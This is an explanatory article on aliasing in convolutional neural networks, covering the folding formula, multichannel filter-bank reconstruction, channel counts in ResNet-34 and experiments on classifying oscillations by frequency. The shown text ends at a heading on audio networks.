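# Aliasing in convolutional neural networks: what learned filters suppress and what redundant channels preserve

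## Sampling, aliasing and the layers that shrink an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model for images and other grid-shaped data. It passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of number grids into another, and usually ends in a prediction, such as which of a thousand kinds of object a photograph shows. Most CNNs shrink the grids along the way. VGG, a well-known design from 2015, halves the height and width five times, so a 224 × 224 image ends up as 7 × 7 grids. Smaller grids take less computation, and each cell summarises a larger part of the image.

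Engineers knew long before neural networks that shrinking an image can cause aliasing. A small grid cannot represent detail as fine as a large one can, and fine detail that isn't removed first reappears as a coarse pattern that the original image never contained. The same effect makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows it with a photograph of a brick wall. Keeping only every fourth pixel turns the regular rows of bricks into speckle, while blurring the photograph first keeps the wall recognisable. Image software therefore blurs images before shrinking them. Standard CNNs have no built-in blurring step, yet they classify images well.

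### What a convolutional layer computes

The grids inside a CNN are called feature maps, or channels. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and a layer deep in a network may output several hundred. To make one output channel, a convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter or kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values under them and adds up the products. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour photograph covers all three channels, so it has 27 weights. Each output channel has its own filter, whose weights are the same at every position and are learned during training.

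After the convolution usually comes a simple non-linear step. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

Signal processing describes a filter by what it does to waves. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, measured here in radians per pixel: frequency 0 is a constant row, and π is a row that alternates at every pixel, the fastest oscillation that a grid can hold. When a wave goes through a convolution, a wave of the same frequency comes out, stronger or weaker and perhaps displaced. The factor that applies at each frequency ω is the filter's frequency response, H(ω). For the small blurring filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ it works out as

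H(ω) = ½(1 + cos ω),

which is 1 for a constant row, ½ at π/2 and 0 at π. The filter leaves slow variation alone and wipes out the fastest, which makes it a low-pass filter.

A convolution on its own can't produce a frequency that its input lacks, but ReLU can. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) passed pure waves through ReLU and found new, higher frequencies in the output. ReLU's sharp corner at zero creates them whenever the input takes both signs. For example, when the input is a wave of frequency 0.3π, the output contains that wave and another at 0.6π, about 0.4 times as strong. So even if the input image is smooth, fine detail can appear a few layers into the network.

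### Taking strides and pooling apart

CNNs shrink their maps in two main ways. A strided convolution moves the filter r pixels at a time instead of one. The stride r is nearly always 2. Max pooling slides a window over each channel, also in steps of r, and keeps the largest value in each window.

Strided convolution and max pooling each combine two operations, and the analysis of aliasing depends on separating them. A convolution with stride 2 gives exactly the same values as applying the filter at every pixel and then keeping every second result in each direction. Keeping every r-th value is called subsampling. Software skips the values it would discard, but this changes only the amount of computation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, similarly splits max pooling into a maximum taken at every position, followed by subsampling. Ribeiro and Schön (2021),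 in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, use both decompositions to examine a network's feature maps immediately before and after subsampling.

*Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) points out that the linear part of any convolutional layer is equivalent to a filter bank, a set of filters with subsampled outputs. Signal processing researchers have studied filter banks for decades, and their theorems apply directly to the linear part of the layer.

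### The sampling theorem and the folding formula

The first of these is the sampling theorem. In the form relevant to CNNs, keeping every r-th value of a sequence loses nothing if the sequence contains only frequencies below π/r, because the discarded values can be recovered from the kept ones by interpolation. The limit π/r is the Nyquist frequency of the coarser grid, which is π/2 for stride 2.

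The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A sequence whose content lies entirely between π/2 and π also survives subsampling by two, because the whole band moves into the empty low frequencies without overlapping, and anyone who knows the original band can move it back. This matters for CNNs because several differently filtered channels can together preserve information that aliasing has scrambled in each one.

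*Foundations of Signal Processing* (Vetterli, Kovačević and Goyal, 2014) uses a short, two-step calculation to show what happens when high and low frequencies are both present. Here x is the original sequence, y is the subsampled sequence with y[m] = x[2m], and X(ω) and Y(ω) are their Fourier transforms, which give the amount of each frequency they contain.

First, multiply x[n] by ½(1 + (−1)ⁿ). This factor is 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones, so it blanks out exactly the values that subsampling will drop. Multiplying a sequence by (−1)ⁿ moves all of its frequencies by π, so the blanked sequence contains ½[X(ω) + X(ω + π)]. Second, close up the gaps. A wave that needed twenty pixels for one cycle now needs ten, so every frequency doubles, and what stood at ω/2 now stands at ω. The result is the folding formula:

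Y(ω) = ½[X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π)].

The first term is the wanted signal, stretched to fit the new grid. The second is unwanted content from the upper half of the frequency range. The formula adds the two, and it is impossible to tell from y alone how much each contributed.

The slow wave cos(0.1πn) begins 1, 0.95, 0.81, 0.59, 0.31, and the fast wave cos(0.9πn) begins 1, −0.95, 0.81, −0.59, 0.31. They differ only in sign, and only at odd positions. Keeping every second value, with n = 2m, turns the slow wave into cos(0.2πm) and the fast one into cos(1.8πm), which is the same sequence because 1.8π and 0.2π add up to 2π. The sum of the two waves therefore becomes one slow wave of double strength, and their difference becomes zero everywhere. In general, a wave at frequency ω folds onto the one at π − ω. The alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1, which has the highest frequency, becomes a constant.

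A filter before the subsampling multiplies each term by its own response:

Y(ω) = ½[H(ω/2)X(ω/2) + H(ω/2 + π)X(ω/2 + π)].

An ideal low-pass filter, with a response of 1 below π/2 and 0 above it, removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Real filters only approximate this. The ¼, ½, ¼ filter passes the slow wave of the example at 98% of its strength and the fast one at 2%, which is close to ideal. For a pair of frequencies closer to π/2, 0.4π and 0.6π, it passes 65% and 35%, so the alias is still about half as strong as the signal. A longer blurring filter suppresses more of the alias, but it also weakens more of the detail just below π/2.

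Images fold in both directions at once. For stride 2 the formula becomes

Y(ω₁, ω₂) = ¼[X(ω₁/2, ω₂/2) + X(ω₁/2 + π, ω₂/2) + X(ω₁/2, ω₂/2 + π) + X(ω₁/2 + π, ω₂/2 + π)],

so that four frequencies merge into one. The patterns cos(0.1πi)cos(0.1πj), cos(0.9πi)cos(0.1πj), cos(0.1πi)cos(0.9πj) and cos(0.9πi)cos(0.9πj), where i and j count rows and columns, all leave the same trace on the smaller grid. For a general stride r, r² frequencies merge, sixteen of them at stride 4. Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves the one-dimensional version for sequences of finite length, which is the case that a computer meets. Folding is absent only when the map contains nothing outside the square from −π/r to π/r in both directions, a condition that *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) imposes explicitly in networks for reading X-rays.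 For stride 2 that square covers a quarter of all the frequencies that the map can hold.

CNN designers usually compensate for a smaller grid by adding channels. Birchfield gives the common rule of thumb, which is to double the number of channels when the height and width are halved. This compensates only partly, because a quarter of the positions with twice the channels gives half as many numbers.

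### From average pooling to learned filters

Around 1990, early CNNs used average pooling, which replaces each window with its mean. This is equivalent to a crude, box-shaped blur followed by subsampling. With a two-pixel window, the blur's response at the Nyquist frequency of the subsampled grid is still 71%. In 2010, Scherer, Müller and Behnke reported that max pooling gave better results on recognition tasks, and it became the default. Later designs such as ResNet, the residual network of 2016, did most of their shrinking with strided convolutions. Both replacements were more accurate than average pooling, but *Frequency Pooling* (2021) notes that average pooling suppresses aliasing better than either. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) describes the same trade-off between average and max pooling. For years designers chose one or the other, until Zhang argued that max pooling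 could include a blur between taking the maximum at every position and subsampling.

Anti-aliasing remained possible after the move to strided convolutions, because a strided convolution filters its input immediately before subsampling, where a signal engineer would put a low-pass filter. Training can give that filter weights like ¼, ½, ¼. Ribeiro and Schön point out that convolutional layers can in principle implement anti-aliasing filters, so a network might learn them without being explicitly trained to.

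How well a network can learn to blur before subsampling depends on the layer. Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that a 1 × 1 filter, which has a single weight per input channel, scales all frequencies equally and so cannot blur. ResNets use such filters in the strided versions of their skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions and add it back at the end. Wider kernels can approximate a low-pass filter more closely, and several small filters in a row can act as one larger filter if no non-linearity between them creates new high frequencies. Max pooling leaves even less room for a learned blur, because the maximum is itself non-linear and comes immediately before the subsampling, with no weights in between.

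Training also may not favour a low-pass filter where one is possible. Fine texture can help to tell classes apart, and a filter that removes all frequencies above π/2 removes that texture.

### Shifted images

Aliasing changes how a network responds when the image moves, which anyone can check without computing a spectrum. An operation is shift-equivariant if moving its input moves its output by the same amount and changes nothing else, and shift-invariant if moving its input leaves its output unchanged. A feature map should be equivariant, so that the response to a cat's ear follows the ear, while a class label should be invariant. Averaging each channel of an equivariant map over all positions gives shift-invariant values, apart from edge effects.

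Convolution at every pixel, ReLU and the dense maximum are all shift-equivariant, but subsampling is not. In Zhang's example, max pooling with a window and stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one pixel (wrapping round at the end), the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Apart from the shift, the dense maximum is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in both cases, but subsampling keeps its even positions (counting from zero) the first time and its odd positions the second. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes the problem to the fixed choice of which positions to keep.

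A stride-2 layer is guaranteed to be shift-equivariant only for shifts by multiples of two pixels. Shifting its input by two pixels moves its output by exactly one position. Each further stride-2 layer doubles the required shift, so after VGG's five pooling layers, equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

When the image in the folding example moves one pixel to the left, the slow wave's output becomes cos(0.2π(m + ½)). This is the old output moved half a position to the left, as it should be when two input pixels make one output position. The individual values change, but they still describe the same curve. The fast wave's output becomes cos(0.2π(m − 4.5)), so its alias moves four and a half positions to the right. The one-pixel shift therefore changes how the genuine pattern and the alias line up, and later layers receive a different mixture. *Accurate Shift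 Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still attributes the instability of CNNs to the two causes that Azulay and Weiss identified some years earlier: aliasing and the different positions at which a shifted image is sampled.

The usual measure of the damage is shift consistency, the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same after a small shift. Zhang computes it by shifting each image twice, by different random amounts, and comparing the two predictions. A network that gave every image the same label would score 100%, so the score means little without the network's accuracy.

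The folding formula leaves open whether training produces filters that keep H small above the Nyquist frequency, so that little folding occurs, and what the network loses if it does not. In a single channel, the merged frequencies cannot be separated again, but every layer of a CNN outputs many channels, and each folds the same input after a different filter.

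## What theory says several aliased channels can preserve

Two channels with different filters mix the same pair of aliased frequencies in different proportions. This gives two equations in two unknowns, which are usually enough to recover both frequency components.

### Two channels, two equations

Pass a row of values x through two filters with frequency responses H₀ and H₁, keep every second value of each result, and call the outputs y₀ and y₁. The folding formula applies to each channel. Writing θ for ω/2, it becomes

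Y₀(2θ) = ½[H₀(θ)X(θ) + H₀(θ + π)X(θ + π)]

Y₁(2θ) = ½[H₁(θ)X(θ) + H₁(θ + π)X(θ + π)].

Anyone who has the two outputs and knows the filters faces only two unknowns at each θ, namely X(θ) and X(θ + π). To eliminate X(θ + π), multiply the equation for Y₀ by H₁(θ + π), multiply the one for Y₁ by H₀(θ + π), and subtract:

H₁(θ + π)Y₀(2θ) − H₀(θ + π)Y₁(2θ) = ½D(θ)X(θ),

where D(θ) = H₀(θ)H₁(θ + π) − H₀(θ + π)H₁(θ).

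Wherever D(θ) is not zero, dividing by ½D(θ) gives X(θ), and the same procedure gives X(θ + π). If D is non-zero at every frequency, the two half-length outputs together determine the whole row, however badly each is aliased.

The simplest pair that meets this condition does no real filtering. One channel keeps the even positions of the row, and the other keeps the odd positions. For the even channel, H₀ = 1. The odd channel reads one pixel further along, which multiplies a wave of frequency θ by e^{iθ}, changing its phase but not its strength, so H₁ = e^{iθ}. Because e^{iπ} = −1, D(θ) = −2e^{iθ}, which has magnitude 2 at every frequency. The even and odd positions are the row's polyphase components, the interleaved subgrids into which a stride divides a signal. Neither channel suppresses any aliasing, but interleaving the two restores the row exactly.

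Two channels fail if their filters are identical, if one is a multiple of the other, or if one is the other shifted by two pixels, which only moves the output by one position. In each case the two products in D are equal and cancel at every frequency. Pairing a filter with its one-pixel shift works better, because D is then −2e^{iθ}H₀(θ)H₀(θ + π), which is zero only where H₀ completely blocks one of the two merging frequencies. The averaging filter [1, 1]/2 has one such gap. Together with its one-pixel shift, it gives the average of every pair of neighbours, and for the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1 all of those averages are zero.

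When an image is downsampled with stride 2, four frequencies merge into one, so each folded frequency has four unknowns. Each channel still supplies one equation, so full recovery takes four channels whose 4 × 4 system has a non-zero determinant. The four polyphase components meet this condition, and so do the filters of a wavelet transform. *A signal processing interpretation of noise-reduction convolutional neural networks* (Zavala-Mondragón, de With and van der Sommen, 2023) describes these filters as one band for low frequencies and three for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. In the simplest version, each filter covers a 2 × 2 block, and the four channels hold the block's average and three differences within it. Average pooling keeps only the average.

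A layer inside a network receives many channels, and its filters mix them. With C input channels and stride 2, there are 4C unknowns at each folded frequency, so the layer needs at least 4C output channels to preserve every possible input. For stride r, it needs at least r²C.

### Generalised sampling and filter banks

Two lines of engineering research reached this result before anyone applied it to CNNs. Unser's review *Sampling* (2000) traces one of them to Athanasios Papoulis, who showed in 1977 that a signal with a limited range of frequencies can be rebuilt from the outputs of m different filters, even when each output is sampled at only 1/m of the usual rate. In Unser's account, the general requirement is to have as many measurements as the signal has degrees of freedom. In *Multichannel Sampling and Reconstruction in Multidimensional Shift-Invariant Spaces*, Ghosh, Mulleti and Seelamantula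 (2026) recall Papoulis's example of a signal and its derivative, each sampled at half the Nyquist rate. Both sets of samples are aliased, but together they determine the signal.

The other line of work came from compression. Engineers who wanted to code speech or images split the signal into frequency bands and subsampled each band, so that the total number of values did not grow. Real filters overlap, so the bands alias. Vaidyanathan (1988) explains in *A Tutorial on Multirate Digital Filter Banks* that the filters that recombine the bands can cancel the aliases. With two bands, the alias term always vanishes if the recombining filters are H₁(θ + π) and −H₀(θ + π), the multipliers from the elimination above. The output is then the input multiplied by ½D(θ). If that factor only scales and delays the signal, the output is otherwise identical to the input, a property called perfect reconstruction.

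*A theory of multirate filter banks* (Vetterli, 1987) stated the conditions for any number of channels in terms of the rank and determinant of a matrix of filters, and *Theory of two-dimensional multirate filter banks* derived them for images sampled in any regular pattern. *Filterbank Reconstruction of Bandlimited Signals from Nonuniform and Generalized Samples* (Eldar and Oppenheim, 2000) connected this work to Papoulis's by treating sampling schemes like his as filter banks. Ghosh and colleagues later wrote the condition for signals of any dimension, including those that don't separate into rows and columns. Their matrix has one row per channel and one column per polyphase component, so it can't have full column rank when there are fewer channels than components.

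A compression engineer designs the splitting and recombining filters together. A classifier has no recombining filters, and nothing in its training objective rewards a large D. The theorems therefore show what a layer's channels can preserve, but not whether trained filters come close to meeting the condition or whether later layers do anything like the elimination.

### Telling a slow wave from a fast one

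The waves cos(0.1πn) and cos(0.9πn) of the previous section become the same sequence when subsampled by two. Two short filters are enough to tell them apart: [1, 1]/2 averages two neighbours, and [1, −1]/2 halves their difference. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wavelets and Filter Banks* gives this pair, the Haar filter bank, up to a scale factor, as the simplest non-trivial example of perfect reconstruction with two channels. For this pair, D(θ) = e^{iθ}, which has magnitude 1 at every θ.

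The averaging filter multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency θ by cos(θ/2), and the difference filter multiplies it by sin(θ/2). At 0.1π these factors are cos 9° and sin 9°, and at 0.9π they are cos 81° and sin 81°.

| Input wave | Frequency after subsampling | Amplitude after [1, 1]/2 | Amplitude after [1, −1]/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(0.1πn) | 0.2π | 0.988 | 0.156 |
| cos(0.9πn) | 0.2π | 0.156 | 0.988 |

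Both channels oscillate at 0.2π whichever wave went in, but the ratio of their amplitudes distinguishes the two inputs. The difference channel is about six times weaker than the averaging channel for the slow wave and about six times stronger for the fast one. For an input of frequency θ, the ratio of the difference channel's amplitude to the averaging channel's is tan(θ/2). This rises steadily from zero as θ goes from 0 to π, so it distinguishes any frequency below π/2 from its alias. Near π/2 the ratios are close together. They are 0.97 and 1.03 for 0.49π and 0.51π, and a little noise would hide the difference.

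Recognising a single wave is much easier than reconstructing an arbitrary input, because a pure wave has three unknowns (frequency, amplitude and phase), while a row of pixels has as many unknowns as pixels. If the input contains both waves at once, the ratio of amplitudes no longer identifies either one, and finding the strength of each requires solving the two equations.

Two channels can identify which of the four patterns that merge at stride 2 is in an image, provided the image contains exactly one of them, although full recovery would take four channels. Suppose the patterns are built from the frequencies 0.1π and 0.9π in each direction. One channel passes the image unfiltered, and the other applies the 2 × 2 kernel with rows [2, 1]/6 and [2, 1]/6. The ratio of the filtered channel's amplitude to the unfiltered channel's is different for each pattern, so it identifies the pattern. The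 ratio is 0.98 if the pattern is slow in both directions, 0.36 if it is fast only along the rows, 0.15 if it is fast only down the columns, and 0.06 if it is fast in both.

Ribeiro and Schön conjecture that this kind of redundancy between channels lets later layers of a CNN recover the information that aliasing scrambles in each channel. Their supporting experiment tests only the easier task of classifying images of single oscillations.

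### Sampling below the Nyquist rate

Ribeiro and Schön also point to sparse recovery, theory about signals that use only a small part of the frequencies available to them. If that part is known in advance, sampling at a rate equal to the total occupied width can suffice. If it is unknown, the minimum average rate doubles, as Mishali and Eldar proved in *Blind Multi-Band Signal Reconstruction* (2007). For a signal with N bands of width B at unknown positions, *From Theory to Practice* (2009) gives the minimum as 2NB, and notes that no saving is possible once the signal occupies more than half of the full range.

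The same factor of two explains the example with four patterns. If only one of the four merging frequencies is present, one channel is enough when we know which frequency it is, and two are needed when we don't. If any two of the four may be present, we need four channels, as many as we would need without sparsity.

Hardware built on this principle resembles a strided convolution with many channels. *Xampling* (2011) describes radio receivers that must cover a wide spectrum containing a few transmissions at unknown frequencies. Each low-rate channel adds up the same slices of the spectrum with its own weights. This deliberate aliasing does no harm because the weights differ and most slices are empty. Recovery requires a non-linear step to find the occupied slices before solving for their contents. A CNN has no such step built in, and its feature maps need not be sparse at the frequencies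 that merge.

### Noise, spare channels and ReLU

A determinant that is not quite zero guarantees recovery only on paper. Consider the filters [0.5, 0.5] and [0.55, 0.45] at stride 2, and let a and b be two neighbouring pixels. The outputs are

y₀ = 0.5a + 0.5b and y₁ = 0.55a + 0.45b,

and solving them gives a = 10y₁ − 9y₀. An error of 0.01 in y₁ becomes an error of 0.1 in a. If both outputs carry independent noise of the same size, the noise in a is about 13 times as large. With the Haar pair a = y₀ + y₁, and the noise grows by a factor of only 1.4. The size of D is 0.1 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

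Unser calls such instabilities the main practical obstacle to generalised sampling. Ghosh and colleagues express the requirement through the smallest singular value of their matrix, the factor by which the channels scale the input they register most weakly. Recovery is stable if this value stays above a fixed positive bound at every frequency, and its inverse is the most that noise can grow. One of their examples uses eight channels for four polyphase components, twice the minimum, yet its smallest singular value is about 0.16, so noise can still grow about sixfold.

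Extra channels still help because each adds an equation, which can never lower the smallest singular value. Adding [0.5, −0.5] to the badly matched pair above and solving all three equations by least squares cuts the noise in *a* from 13 times the noise in the outputs to 1.2 times. Even an exact copy of an existing channel is useful if its noise is independent, since averaging the two reduces the error. In a CNN, a copy computed from the same feature map inherits the errors already in that map, so averaging can only reduce errors that arise afterwards. Improving resolving power requires a filter that responds differently to the merging frequencies.

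The derivation so far covers only the linear part of a layer, but the ReLU after it can also discard information. If the difference channel holds −0.3 for some pair of pixels, the ReLU outputs 0, which shows only that the second pixel was at least as bright as the first. A second channel with the negated filter [−1, 1]/2 holds 0.3 at that position. Subtracting the second channel from the first restores the original value, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u.

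Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues describe the general rule, which comes from work by Ye and colleagues on image-denoising networks. A convolution followed by ReLU can preserve every possible signal only if it has at least twice as many output channels as input channels, with filters in pairs of opposite sign. Stride 2 in an image requires four output channels per input channel, so the two requirements together call for eight. A network can also avoid this loss by adding a constant large enough to keep a channel's values positive, but ReLU then has no effect on that channel.

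The rule concerns preserving arbitrary signals, which a classifier does not need to do. A filter that detects an edge of one polarity may be more useful after ReLU removes its response to the opposite polarity.

### Counting values through ResNet-34

These requirements give a simple upper limit when applied to a real network. ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, shrinks a 224 × 224 colour image in five steps.

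| Point in the network | Channels × height × width | Values | Relative to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1 |
| After the first convolution | 64 × 112 × 112 | 802,816 | 5.33 |
| After max pooling | 64 × 56 × 56 | 200,704 | 1.33 |
| After the first doubling of channels | 128 × 28 × 28 | 100,352 | 0.67 |
| After the second doubling | 256 × 14 × 14 | 50,176 | 0.33 |
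| After the third doubling | 512 × 7 × 7 | 25,088 | 0.17 |

The first convolution has a stride of 2, which merges four frequencies in each of three colours and so produces 12 unknowns. Its 64 channels are more than enough to resolve them, since 24 would be enough even if every filter were paired with its negative. Max pooling then cuts the number of values to a quarter, but that is still more than the image contained, so counting alone does not show that pooling must lose anything.

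Once ResNet-34 has reduced an image to 100,352 values, it must give some different images the same output. ReLU, max pooling and convolution are all continuous, and no continuous function can map every image of 150,528 independent values to 100,352 values without such collisions. This limit applies to the set of all possible pixel grids, most of which look like static. Photographs are far more regular, which is why they compress well, so the later stages of ResNet-34 could in principle keep most of what distinguishes one photograph from another. The final average over positions leaves only 512 values.

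### The equivalent sampling rate

Researchers who want to decide which frequencies count as aliased have turned this counting into a formula. Chen, Gu and Fu (2024), in *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing*, argue that the usual Nyquist frequency for stride 2 is too low when a layer has a wide kernel and adds channels. They define an equivalent sampling rate,

ESR = min(K, √(C_out/C_in)) × √(H_out·W_out / (H_in·W_in)),

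where K is the width of the kernel, C the number of channels, and H and W the height and width of the feature map before and after the layer. The second factor is simply one divided by the stride. The first raises the rate when extra channels are available, but never beyond what the kernel can read.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the formula with four 2 × 2 kernels that each copy a different pixel of the block, producing the polyphase components. With four times as many channels at stride 2, the rate is min(2, 2) × ½ = 1, which is correct because nothing is lost. The common design of a 3 × 3 kernel, stride 2 and doubled channels gives min(3, √2) × ½ = √2/2, or about 0.71, which moves the Nyquist frequency from π/2 to about 0.71π. For a 1 × 1 kernel, the first factor is 1 however many channels the layer adds, so the rate stays at ½. This is correct for the strided 1 × 1 convolutions in ResNet's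 skip connections, which read only one pixel in four.

When the kernel is wide enough, the square of the equivalent sampling rate is the number of output values divided by the number of input values. In ResNet-34, the step from 200,704 to 100,352 values gives a squared rate of ½, so the rate is about 0.71. The rate measures capacity and does not depend on the filters' weights. A layer in which half the filters duplicate the other half has the same rate as a layer with well-chosen filters, even though the determinant is zero for the first and may be large for the second.

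Even at a rate of 0.71, each channel still folds every frequency above π/2. The formula shows only that the channels together have room for a square of frequencies extending to 0.71π. Chen and colleagues nevertheless use this raised threshold in an aliasing score, the share of a feature map's power that lies above it. A wave at 0.6π in a doubled-channel layer therefore does not count as aliased, even though the channels may not separate it from the wave at 0.4π that it folds onto.

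### Networks that lose nothing

A network can be built to satisfy the reconstruction condition at every step. The best-known example is i-RevNet (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018). It replaces lossy subsampling with a rearrangement that moves the four values in each 2 × 2 block of a feature map into four separate channels, which are the map's polyphase components. Its other layers are also invertible. They split the channels into two groups and add a function of one group to the other, which can be undone by computing the same function and subtracting it. The network is invertible up to the final layers that produce the class, and it classified ImageNet photographs about as accurately as comparable ResNets.

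The result shows that a CNN can classify well without throwing away detail at each reduction, but not that an ordinary CNN keeps the detail. Preserving everything also requires many channels. Five such rearrangements of a 224 × 224 colour image produce 3,072 channels of 7 × 7, compared with 512 in ResNet-34. An invertible layer may also respond unstably to movement, since a one-pixel shift exchanges the contents of its polyphase channels.

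Later designs replace the bare rearrangement with filter banks. Zavala-Mondragón and colleagues recommend reversible resampling in denoising networks because ordinary pooling blurs the result. Tarafdar (2026), in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, built network layers from perfect-reconstruction wavelet filter banks and from shearlets, which divide an image's detail by direction more finely than wavelets do. One of these networks segments three-dimensional brain scans with 4.52 million parameters. Its overlap with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.90 for white matter and 0.60 for lesions. The filter banks in these layers have learnable gains, so training can still weaken a frequency band. A learned gain of zero would remove the band and lose its information, as the weights of an ordinary strided convolution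 can.

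## Experiments on telling oscillations apart

An ordinary CNN can learn filters that keep merged frequencies separable, but training does not require it to. Ribeiro and Schön tested whether CNNs learn such filters, using a synthetic task in which the network must classify patterns by frequency alone. If subsampling erased the difference between two frequencies, the network could not label them correctly.

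### The task

Each input is a 32 × 32 image of one oscillation,

x(i, j) = cos(ω₁i + θ₁) cos(ω₂j + θ₂) + Aα(i, j),

where i and j count rows and columns, and the network has to name the pair (ω₁, ω₂). Each frequency is one of the 20 multiples of π/20 from 0 to 0.95π, which gives 400 classes. The phases θ₁ and θ₂ are random for every image, so each class appears in many displaced versions. The last term is noise. At each pixel α takes an independent random value between −½ and ½, and A sets its strength.

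Ribeiro and Schön used 20,000 images for training (50 per class) and 10,000 for testing (25 per class). They trained every model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 that dropped to 0.0001 at epoch 35.

The task tests fine frequency resolution as well as aliasing. Two neighbouring frequencies differ by only four-fifths of a cycle over the full 32 pixels, so in noise a network has to combine evidence from distant parts of the image to tell them apart. It also has to separate pairs such as 0.1π and 0.9π, which differ greatly in the image but alias to the same frequency at stride 2.

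### How far subsampling alone would get

We can use the formula for the images to judge the accuracies. If a classifier saw only every second pixel, a wave of frequency ω would become cos(2ωm + θ), and one of frequency π − ω would become cos(2ωm − θ). Because the phase θ is random, the classifier could not tell the two frequencies apart. If we write the frequencies as kπ/20, it would confuse k with 20 − k. The exceptions are 0, because 20 is not among the classes, and 10, which is its own partner.

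| Pixels kept in each direction | Values of k that merge | Groups in one direction | Groups in two directions | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 20 | 400 | 100% without noise |
| Every second | 1 and 19, 2 and 18, and so on to 9 and 11 | 11 | 121 | 30% |
| Every fourth | 0 and 10; 1, 9, 11 and 19; 2, 8, 12 and 18; 3, 7, 13 and 17; 4, 6, 14 and 16; 5 and 15 | 6 | 36 | 9% |

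The classifier cannot tell the classes within a group apart, so it can do no better than always predict the same one. Since all classes are equally common, it gets one class per group right, which is 121 of 400 classes when every second pixel is kept and 36 of 400 when every fourth is kept. Ribeiro and Schön's residual networks subsample twice, for the same total reduction as keeping every fourth pixel.

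Blurring the image first lowers the maximum possible accuracy. An ideal low-pass filter before the first subsampling keeps the 100 classes with both frequencies below π/2 and turns the other 300 into blank images. A classifier could then get those 100 classes right, plus one more by giving the same guess for every blank image, for an accuracy of about 25%. A network therefore does better on this task if it lets high frequencies through. Unsurprisingly, Ribeiro and Schön found that more than half of the intermediate frequency components alias in the trained network.

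### Wider networks and deeper ones

Ribeiro and Schön compared the accuracy of ResNets and fully connected networks with different numbers of parameters. They enlarged the ResNets in three ways: by adding channels while keeping the same number in every layer, by adding channels while doubling the number at each downsampling step, or by adding layers while keeping the number of channels fixed. The fully connected networks had one or two hidden layers, with every unit of the first connected to every pixel and no subsampling of the image.

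Although they subsample, the ResNets were more accurate than the fully connected networks. When the noise was stronger, adding channels could improve accuracy. Adding layers did not help and sometimes made the results worse, though on their conference poster Ribeiro and Schön wrote only that depth "does not help much". A 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2% at A = 1, where the typical noise at a pixel is more than half the typical value of the oscillation.

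Even the best possible classifier would make some errors at that noise level. In 39 of the 400 classes at least one frequency is 0, so one factor of the pattern is a constant, cos θ, that scales the whole image. In about 3% of those images the constant is below 0.05 in absolute value, and the noise often hides the faint pattern. Such images make up about 0.3% of the test set, while the network misclassified 0.8%.

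The ResNet's 99.2% accuracy is far above the 9% ceiling, so it must have preserved information through its strides that the surviving pixels alone would not contain. This follows without comparing the ResNet to another network.

Ribeiro and Schön also take the ResNets' lead over the fully connected networks as strong evidence that CNNs get around aliasing. This is less convincing, because random phases put fully connected networks at a separate disadvantage. Changing a wave's phase shifts it, and a CNN's convolutions and final averaging remove most of the effect of a shift. A fully connected network has to learn from 50 examples per class that shifted copies of a wave belong to the same class. It could lose to a CNN even if aliasing harmed the CNN somewhat. A CNN of the same size without strides would be a fairer comparison.

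The advantage of width over depth is better evidence for redundancy. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in each layer, but deepening a network adds parameters too. Because the deeper networks did not improve, the number of parameters alone can't explain the gain. However, besides providing redundancy at the strides, extra channels give every layer more filters. With noisy inputs, more filters tuned to particular frequencies are useful even without aliasing. Deeper networks can also be harder to train, which would hold them back regardless of redundancy or the number of filters.

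The results fit the redundancy hypothesis, but a network could solve the task without relying on redundancy.

### Why one oscillation per image is an easy case

Every image contains exactly one pattern, always with the same amplitude. In the earlier example with four merging patterns, the unfiltered channel served only to measure the amplitude. When the amplitude is known, the strength of the filtered channel is enough to identify the pattern, at least when there is little noise.

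According to *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024), even exact reconstruction after striding is possible if at most one frequency in each merging set is active and the decoder maps it back to its original frequency. A single oscillation meets the first condition unless its frequency is exactly π/2, where its positive and negative frequencies fold onto each other. A photograph can have content at all the merging frequencies at once, which never happens in the oscillation task.

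A ResNet can also detect a wave's frequency before any subsampling. The standard ResNet-20 for 32 × 32 images runs seven convolutions at full resolution before the first strided layer, so each value entering that layer can depend on a 15 × 15 block of pixels. With ReLU, the network can simply encode the frequency in channel averages. A wave of amplitude *a* averages zero, but after ReLU it averages *a*/π. If two channels use the Haar filters, their rectified outputs average 0.31 and 0.05 for a wave of frequency 0.1π, and 0.05 and 0.31 for one of 0.9π. Subsampling cannot alias these averages because they are constants, so later layers could read the frequency from them without having to undo any aliasing.

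The standard ResNet-20 also does not have to discard information for lack of space. Its three stages have 16 channels of size 32 × 32, 32 of size 16 × 16, and 64 of size 8 × 8. The last stage holds 4,096 values, four times the number of pixels in the image. ResNet-34, by contrast, ends with far fewer values than its input has.

### Audio networks with few filters and long strides

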